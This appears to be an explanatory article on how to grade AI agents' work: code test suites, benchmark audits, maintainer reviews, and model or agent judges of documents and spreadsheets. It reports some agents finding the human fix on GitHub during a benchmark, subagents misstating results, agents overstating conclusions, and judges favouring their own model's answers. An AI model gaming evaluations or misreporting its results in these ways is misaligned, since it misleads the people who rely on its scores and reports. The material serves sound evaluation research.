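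When a result is machine-checked, the proof assistant confirms that the formal statement follows from the assumptions in the file, but not that it matches the statement in the manuscript. If a manuscript claims a result for all dimensions and the Lean file proves it only for two, the file will pass even though the manuscript's claim is unproved. The grader should run the file, look for unproved assumptions and have a mathematician compare the two statements. Whether the result is new or important has to be judged separately.

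### Conclusions from the agent's own experiments

An agent can run an experiment, report the numbers correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers do not support. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two detailed examples. The researchers took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were not online, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for model calls and further credits for computing. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

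The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing.

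The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. The personality paper's reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits and that one of its measures might be circular. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

The detector paper made an unsupported claim that no signal from inside the model could work. The agent had shown only that several such signals failed, and the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the conclusion a "huge leap". The agent also proposed a detector that didn't use the model's internals. Its score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in data to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

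Checking the agents' records would not have exposed these faults. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more convincing. Subagents misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. The papers failed because their experiments were too narrow to support their conclusions, and only someone who understood the research question could judge that.

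AI reviewers identified many of the same weaknesses while the agents were working. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that a better one was impossible. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A grader should therefore check whether a revision fixed a weakness or only disclosed it.

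Two papers are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering well and the research badly, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome, and the median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%. Even if each paper had a 30% chance and the outcomes were independent, both would be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

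The grading may also have been biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers disclose that some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which may have influenced the study. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review, regardless of anyone's opinion of the research.

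The researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to see whether the original model or its software explained the failures. By their analysis, this agent's experiments were also too small and it made no new contribution, although it found a dataset with real changes. This makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, but the study still covers only two research questions. The researchers plan to test more papers and newer models.

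The study also leaves open whether AI reviewers could replace the human experts. The reviewer built into the agents' setup rejected every draft, and the experts rejected both final papers. But the test included no good paper, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

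## Grading code

A grader can run code to check whether it does what the brief asked, which isn't possible with an argument in a research paper. Graders usually use a *test suite*, a set of small programs that each call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Most coding benchmarks rely on test suites because they are easy to rerun, but a suite can miss faults and a test can be wrong.

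### From tests to a verdict

SWE-bench, published in 2023, set the pattern for many coding benchmarks. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each problem starts from an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before merging it.

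SWE-bench Verified is a version with 500 problems that people have checked. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how its builders chose them:

1. They collected pull requests from open-source Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file.
3. They ran the tests before and after each change, and kept the changes that turned at least one failing test into a passing one.
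4. Software engineers removed problems with vague issues or overly restrictive tests.

The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. When it finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests on the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The tests in one group fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The tests in the other group passed before the change and must still pass, which shows that the agent has not broken anything they cover. If *R* is the original code, *X* is the agent's change and *R* ∘ *X* is the code with the change applied, then

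verdict = pass if every test in both groups passes on *R* ∘ *X*, and fail otherwise.

There is no partial credit, so a change fails even if it passes 99 of 100 tests. Adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. A longer suite therefore catches more wrong solutions, at the risk of rejecting more correct ones.

The verdict also depends on the computer that runs the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the setup used by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch runs each problem in a container, an isolated system with the software versions that the project needed at the time. The container has no network access, and Epoch deletes all project history after the date of the issue because that history includes the developers' own fix. These precautions are necessary because agents can find the human fix, as several did on GitHub in an early METR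 study. METR had to exclude those runs.

Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some of these problems' tests need network access and would fail whatever the agent wrote. A grader can find such tests in advance by running the suite on a solution known to be correct.

### Tests that are too loose or too strict

Suppose Northway Charging calculates its average demand charge with a function called `average_charge`. The function averages over stations, so it returns $18 per kilowatt for the bills in the previous section, but the company pays $19.50. The brief tells an agent to divide the total demand charges by the total kilowatts. The table shows the results of four possible tests on the original code, a correct fix, and a wrong fix that takes the simple average of the urban rate and the other rate.

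| Test | Original code | Correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stations pay $15; expects $15 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Northway's bills; expects $19.50 | Fail ($18) | Pass | Pass |
| Each urban station uses three times as much power as before; expects $21.75 | Fail ($18) | Pass | Fail ($19.50) |
| Looks for a helper function named `total_kilowatts` | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A suite with only the first two tests is too loose, because the wrong fix passes both. It gets Northway's bills right only because urban and other stations use the same total power, so the plain average of $24 and $15, which is $19.50, happens to be correct. The wrong fix fails the test with unequal use.

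The last test is too strict because it requires a function named `total_kilowatts`, which the brief doesn't mention. The developer who wrote the test had used that function in their own fix. An agent that solves the problem without it fails, even though its answers are all correct.

OpenAI found tests that reject valid solutions to a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make diagrams show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before the tests examine any diagram. In sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent only one. Models often fix that one correctly and fail the tests for the other two.

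One safeguard is to check that every test follows from a requirement in the agent's instructions. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) uses two language models to check its hidden tests this way. The models agreed on all 300 changes in the benchmark, but their agreement is reassuring only if they don't tend to miss the same problems.

A more direct way to check the tests is to try to get a bad solution past them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. The person who creates each task writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted. They also write a valid solution that differs from the standard one and check that it passes. A developer grading a single change could do both in a few minutes for a function as small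 as `average_charge`.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Code can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 agent-written changes, and the main analysis covered 95 issues. The agents ran on five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. According to the counts in METR's appendix, 265 changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to look for false fails.

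The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the date of each issue. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the change. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

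Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the code. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they rated the changes about 90% of the way to acceptable.

METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human one:

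adjusted acceptance rate = (share of the model's changes that maintainers accept) ÷ 0.68.

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%, because its changes were accepted half as often as the human changes. Any change that failed the tests counts as rejected.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate (standard error 2.7, 95% range roughly 19 to 30 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 21%. The adjustment divides 21% by 0.68, which gives 31%, so maintainers would still turn down nearly half of the changes that passed.

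The adjustment depends on 47 changes, and METR's error margins do not include the uncertainty in the 68%. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be from 55% to 81%. At 55%, the gap would shrink to about 18 points, which is still large. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, because their own projects had merged them. That would have made the 68% too high and the gap too wide.

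The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so pytest's larger gap could come from the project or from that person's standards.

#### Why the maintainers rejected changes

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes did not resolve the issue, or contained bugs. Others resolved it but broke other code. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

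A change that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a false pass by any standard, because the tests are meant to catch the bug. A working change with poor style is a false pass only if the brief asked for code that the project could merge. If the user only needed a script to run once, the pass may be correct.

The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a passing change did not work properly. With Claude Opus 4, fewer changes failed the tests, but many of the extra passes fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

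#### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also used only one benchmark and one agent setup, and the issues were old.

METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

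The size of the gap matters more for forecasts. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when tests decided success. When maintainers decided, that task length fell to about 8 minutes. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

#### The smaller study from 2025

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, had already found a similar problem. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found that none was ready to merge as submitted.

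Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't work correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

The tasks were harder than those in the 2026 study, which may partly explain why the result looks harsher. The human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and missing tests counted against the agent. The reviewers were also METR staff, who knew an AI had written the code.

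#### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now about a year old, and newer models may well do better with maintainers. FrontierCode, from June 2026, offers some indirect evidence. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and defined what they would merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

These scores can't be used to extend METR's results. The maintainers wrote the criteria but did not review each change, and the tasks were chosen to be difficult. The score is also a weighted average, and any change that fails a mandatory criterion gets zero. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the current version "Not enough info".

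Data on real pull requests are more plentiful but harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research showing that projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though people had to revise nearly half of those first. It also cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. An older study of 659,501 pull requests from human developers found that knowing the maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A merge is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the code, and a rejection may have little to do with the code's quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, also start from the suspicion that merge decisions are an unreliable measure of what agents can do.

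### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

METR's study mostly concerns false passes. OpenAI's two audits in 2026 looked at the tests themselves and found many that would produce false fails.

The first audit examined SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to be free of such flaws. In 2024, expert engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three people on each, and kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slowdown.

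It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example.
- In 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description left out, as in the sympy example.
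- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The true error rate is probably higher than 16%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Some of those could easily have tests that are too loose, since a model tends to pass such tests and the audit selected problems that o3 often failed.

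Overly strict tests distort scores more when a model has seen the answers in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for Django, the project that the problem comes from. A model that didn't remember the name could write a correct solution and still fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

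A few months later, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and read the code for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

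The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

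Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through loose tests, a lucky guess or a memory of the original fix. So you can't correct a high score by removing all the broken tasks from the failures.

A smaller audit tried to measure both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, collected solutions from ten model setups, and had a language model decide whether each one worked. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the solutions the model judged wrong and rejected 24% of those it judged correct, though the model's verdicts could be wrong. Datacurve also makes a rival benchmark, on which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%, so independent confirmation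 would be useful.

### Why METR found only one false fail

METR's check of SWE-bench Verified seems to contradict OpenAI's first audit. Maintainers reviewed the 31 agent-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid change, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit.

Most of the difference comes from how each organisation chose its sample. OpenAI started with problems that a strong model kept failing. Tests that reject correct solutions can cause such failures, so they were bound to be more common in its sample than in the benchmark as a whole. METR's 31 changes, which came from a pilot and a later check, were not a random sample either. They may have included work by older models, whose code more often fails because it is wrong.

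The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected a particular change that a maintainer would have merged. METR would therefore not count a false fail if the agent's change was wrong, or worked but was too messy to merge, however bad the test was.

Twenty-seven issues are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if METR had chosen them at random, one false fail in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as almost one in five, and therefore with the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit.

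METR's main result counts every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. If false fails are common, maintainers would have accepted some of those changes, and the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points. METR found similar results when it corrected for a false-fail rate of 3.7%, but that correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated rate.

### Checks that go beyond tests

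Some of the maintainers' objections can be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes constraints from real code reviews and checks them separately from whether the code works. Of the 644 repairs that worked, 221 (about 34%) broke the constraints. The agents were given the constraints along with the task, so unfamiliarity with a project's habits can't explain the failures.

Other objections need a different kind of check. FrontierCode combines ordinary tests with several:

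| Check | How it works | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Build and style commands | The grader runs the project's own tools, and any error is a fail | Code that does not compile or breaks formatting rules |
| Scope | A program compares the changed files and lines with set limits, sometimes with help from a model | Edits that nobody asked for |
| The agent's tests on the old code | The new tests must fail there | Tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed |
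| Adapted tests | A model changes details such as function names in the tests to fit the agent's solution, then runs them | Correct solutions that fixed tests would reject |
| Model review | A model reads the change and grades it against a written criterion | Code that is hard to read or badly structured |

The style and scope checks are mostly forms of static analysis, examining code without running it. They are easy to run and repeatable, but they provide little evidence of whether the code works.

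Running the agent's tests on the old code is especially useful for a single change, where no hidden test suite exists and the agent has supplied its own. If the tests pass on code that still has the bug, they are no evidence of a fix. If a test fails, the grader should still read the error message, since a new test may fail on the old code only because it calls a function that did not exist yet.

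Adapted tests would have prevented the false fail in the pylint example, but a model that is allowed to rewrite a test to fit a solution could also remove the part that the solution fails. A person should therefore check what the model changed.

One FrontierCode task shows why a grader has to read the code as well as test it. The task requires a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made correct use of the function mandatory, so the model's change failed.

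Testing a model that reviews code requires reliable answers to compare its reviews against, and researchers increasingly use models to produce those answers too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that language-model agents applied the labelling rules to their 90 code changes and that each author checked 30. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also classified part of the data. Any mistake it tends to make could therefore appear in both its reviews and the answers used to judge them.

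#### Trace2Eval

Many coding requests don't resemble the bug fixes in SWE-bench. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace2Eval* that bug fixing made up 67.4% of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench but only 13.8% of the real coding requests they could classify. A request such as "build me a page for managing orders" may have no existing tests and no single correct solution.

One grader for coding agents' work was built from 20,000 anonymised sessions between users and agents in June and July 2026. Its developers selected 129 tasks and reconstructed the files and software each user had at the start. Agents then attempted the tasks, and a judge scored each result 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 dimensions.

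The judge assesses seven of the dimensions from the source code. The other four require running the program or viewing it on a screen: whether the code runs, whether its data are authentic, how well the interface works and how clearly it presents information. Separate agents collect this evidence and pass it to the judge. The process runs three times, and a program combines the scores.

In one task, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro built the server side of a workflow management tool but left a placeholder where the user interface should have been. Tests of the server functions could have passed even though nobody could have used the tool. The judge gave the interface and the presentation of information 0 points each. After this feedback, the agent added pages, forms and navigation, and both scores rose to 2.

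To test the judge, Shi and colleagues had two people score each result independently and a third settle the reference score. The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a result was usable, compared with 92.9% for people. But "usable" means any score above 0. An online shop built by an agent running on MiniMax-M3 scored 1 for running properly, so it would count as usable, even though mismatched addresses between the pages and the server still interrupted the user's workflow after a revision. On exact scores, the judge matched human agreement on only some dimensions, and the researchers say it needs further work.

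Feedback from the judge raised total scores by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Giving the agent the original request again helped less. The gain fits METR's warning that a single attempt understates what agents can do, but the same judge and rubric graded both versions, so part of it may come from satisfying that judge. Revision also lowered scores on between 9 and 34 of the 129 tasks in each of the 18 combinations with published counts.

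As with the charging rubric, a weighted total can hide the failure of an essential requirement. Trace2Eval gives 20% of the weight to whether a program runs properly, so based on the weights alone, a program that does not start could lose only a fifth of its points.

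## Grading documents, spreadsheets and other professional work

A spreadsheet is partly a program, so a grader can test it much like code. Suppose Northway asks two agents for a workbook with its electricity bills on one sheet and the average demand charge on another, so that the finance team can see the effect of a change in rates. Both workbooks show the correct average, $19.50 per kilowatt. One agent entered a formula that divides total charges by total kilowatts, while the other typed in 19.5. If the grader raises the urban rate from $24 to $30, the average in the first workbook changes to $22.50, but the second still shows $19.50.

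The two workbooks look identical on paper, so a grader has to open the files to notice the difference.

### What a text copy leaves out

Someone has to convert an office file to text or images before a model judge can grade it. A plain text copy can lose:

- formulas, because the copy often contains only their results
- links between sheets or files, which show whether a figure in a report comes from the workbook delivered with it
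- layout, such as a sentence that runs off the edge of a slide
- charts, colours and highlighting

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that operate a computer, gives the example of a user who wants a PDF with overdue invoices highlighted. The text of that PDF would list every invoice whether or not the agent had highlighted any.

Visual faults can be common in files that AI models produce. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found stray black squares in over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. When they told the model to convert its files to images and look at them before handing them over, the squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. A judge working from extracted text could have missed both problems.

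Images have the opposite weakness, since a picture of Northway's summary sheet shows $19.50 but no formula. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its model judge different material for different file types, including spreadsheet formulas, rendered pages and sampled video frames. This recovers much of what a text copy loses, but the judge still can't change an input and recalculate the spreadsheet.

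In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,464 criteria for investment-banking tasks by the main check each one needed. The largest group, 21.2%, required the grader to recalculate a figure. Another 16.5% concerned appearance, and 9.2% required tracing a value from one place to another. A grader can check many of the rest from the text alone, including the 16.2% that require only that a stated number be correct.

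### How an agent judge inspects a file

An agent judge opens the files itself. One example is Gandalf, which the company Handshake AI built to grade bankers' spreadsheets, presentations and memos. It works as follows:

1. Gandalf starts after the graded agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, so it can't alter the originals.
2. It receives the task, the criteria, the graded agent's final message and guidance on the profession's conventions, such as when a cost should appear as a negative number.
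3. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and which checks to run. It can run code and query the same market data and company filings as the graded agent.
4. It records whether the criterion is met, with its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

On the Northway workbook, a judge like this could read the formula behind the average, change the urban rate in its copy and recalculate. It could also render the sheet as an image to check that no column is cut off. If it found a typed number instead of a formula, it should cite the cell, for instance "Summary sheet, cell B4: 19.5 entered as a value", so that the finance team could confirm the fault in a few seconds.

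The recalculation matters even when the formula looks right. An Excel file stores each formula with its last result, and a program that edits the file may leave old results in place. A judge that reads only the stored result could pass or fail the workbook on an outdated number.

The graded agent's final message is a self-report, so a judge that sees it may accept a claim such as "all totals are linked to the bills" without checking the links.

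The judge's computer can also differ from the client's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their automated grader lacks some fonts, so it displays certain files differently. It also has no internet access, runs only Python code and struggles with non-speech audio. They mark 12 of their 220 public tasks as ones the grader cannot grade.

### How accurate agent judges are

In the 2024 comparison by Zhuge and colleagues, an agent judge agreed with people more often than a model judge did, but the study covered only software. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested Gandalf on office files. Its 100 tasks took bankers an average of five hours each, and each task has about 150 criteria. Gandalf matched the bankers' verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, while bankers agreed with one another on 84.6%. Over repeated runs, Gandalf's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage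 points, so benchmark averages seem stable, though individual verdicts could still change between runs in ways that cancel out.

Dücker and colleagues then compared Gandalf with three other graders. Two bankers independently judged every criterion on 24 deliverables, working from the original files. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final answers. The graders work in different ways:

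- Gandalf opens the files and chooses its own steps.
- Archipelago extracts the contents of changed files and gives them to a model.
- AutoRubric gives a model the transcript, including every tool call and result, but not the files.
- Agent-as-a-Judge, the 2024 system, opens files but follows a largely fixed procedure.

The table shows the percentage of criteria each grader got wrong. The last row comes from a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and arranging appointments.

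| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| Match a stated figure | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Inspect appearance | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 28.8 |
| Check disclosures and narrative | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| All banking criteria | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
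| All personal-assistant criteria | 5.3 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 19.8 |

Gandalf made the fewest errors overall, but on banking work it was only about one point better than a grader that never opened the files interactively. Lau and colleagues are right that a grader can't verify a formula once a text copy has replaced it with its value, but too few criteria depended on such details to change the total much. Many criteria stated the expected number, so a grader only had to find it.

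The personal-assistant tasks produced a much larger gap. The state of the messaging service shows whether an agent sent a message, but a copy of the documents may not. AutoRubric had access to the tool calls that sent the messages, so it did nearly as well as Gandalf.

All four graders had difficulty judging appearance. Even Gandalf got about one appearance criterion in six wrong, so a client who cares about a presentation's design should have a person look at the slides.

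#### When more tools do not help

The 2024 agent judge opened files but made far more mistakes than AutoRubric, which couldn't open any. Dücker and colleagues attribute this to the judge's fixed procedure and its general-purpose file reader, which extracts formulas and layout only with difficulty, though the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. It does show that an agent judge can miss evidence that a model finds in the transcript.

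They also switched off Gandalf's access to market data and company filings, and its accuracy at finding failed criteria barely changed. Every combination they tried had an F1 score between 0.873 and 0.881, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a grader misses failures or raises false alarms. A likely reason is that the graded agents had already saved the relevant data in their folders. An outside source would matter more if the agent had saved the wrong filing.

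The written guidance on banking conventions didn't raise the score either. It made Gandalf stricter, so Gandalf caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms.

#### How many criteria to grade at once

A judge can grade work against a long rubric in one session or start a new session for each criterion. Separate sessions prevent one verdict from influencing the next. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), for example, each of five criteria has its own judge with its own copy of the evidence, and no judge sees another's verdict. But the judge has to reopen the same files in each session.

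Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria per session:

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of grading 24 deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Reducing the group size improved the score until groups reached 16 criteria. Below that, the cost kept rising but the score didn't improve. The differences are small, and the smallest groups tested had four criteria, so the test doesn't show how well a separate session for each criterion would work. For a rubric with a hundred items, groups of about 16 seem a reasonable starting point, perhaps with separate sessions for the few criteria that decide acceptance.

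The choice of model made a bigger difference. With two sessions per deliverable, Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 to 0.895 across eight models.

All these results come from the team that built Gandalf. Each of the 24 banking tasks had only one deliverable. Dücker and colleagues have published the banking data, so others can repeat that part of the test, but they have not published the personal-assistant data.

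### Choosing the better of two deliverables

Some qualities are hard to write down as criteria, such as whether an analysis is persuasive or a plan is sensible. A grader may still be able to say which of two deliverables is better. GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, compares deliverables this way. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

For each public task, experts in the occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style can identify it, and Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name.

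A comparison is recorded as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give scores *a* and *b*, then

agreement = average of 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

Two graders get an agreement score of 0 when they choose different winners and 0.5 when one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement was 70.8% among human experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would have 50% agreement, so the experts were about 21 points above chance and the automated grader about 16.

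The automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and it is poorly suited to comparing OpenAI's models with those of other companies.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used a judge from a different model family, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same 220 tasks. They gave it the rubric, the source material and both deliverables with identifying details removed. They balanced which deliverable came first because a judge may favour one position. The judge's verdict on whether the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's matched that of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%.

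#### Why winning does not mean acceptable

An AI's win rate depends on the work it is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues compared the same AI deliverables with two sets of expert work, one made without AI and one made with it. The AI deliverables won or tied about half as often against the expert work made with AI. Their quality was the same in both comparisons, so a client couldn't decide from the win rate alone whether to accept them.

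Both deliverables may also be unusable. If two agents write safety instructions for Northway's technicians and both leave out the step of switching off the power, a grader who only chooses between them will pick the better-written version and may never record that neither is safe.

Losing a comparison doesn't prove that work is unacceptable either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate a sample of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred the AI's work. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, the experts judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version.

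A comparison is most useful for choosing between agents or drafts. Before accepting the winning deliverable, a client still needs an overall judgment of it on its own.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric judges each deliverable on its own, so the result doesn't depend on an opponent. DuMateBench applies this method to 200 tasks taken from real sessions on DuMate, an agent platform. Its score has two parts:

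*F* = 0.3 × *P* + 0.7 × *J*.

*P* is the share of fixed checks that the deliverable passes. A program runs the checks, and about 93% of them test whether a file exists, has a valid format or includes required content. *J* is the weighted average of the model judge's ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge rates each criterion from 0 to 4, using written descriptions of the levels, and gives its evidence.

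In one task, an agent had to write an investor report whose figures all matched the documents supplied. It gave the trading lot size as 2,000 shares instead of the reference figure of 2,500. As with the charging rubric, a weighted score can stay high even if such an error makes the report unfit to send to investors.

Niu and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human graders, so the reliability of the larger part of the score is unknown. DuMate's own agent ranked first with all four models tested, which makes independent checking more important.

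#### Why a full score does not mean good

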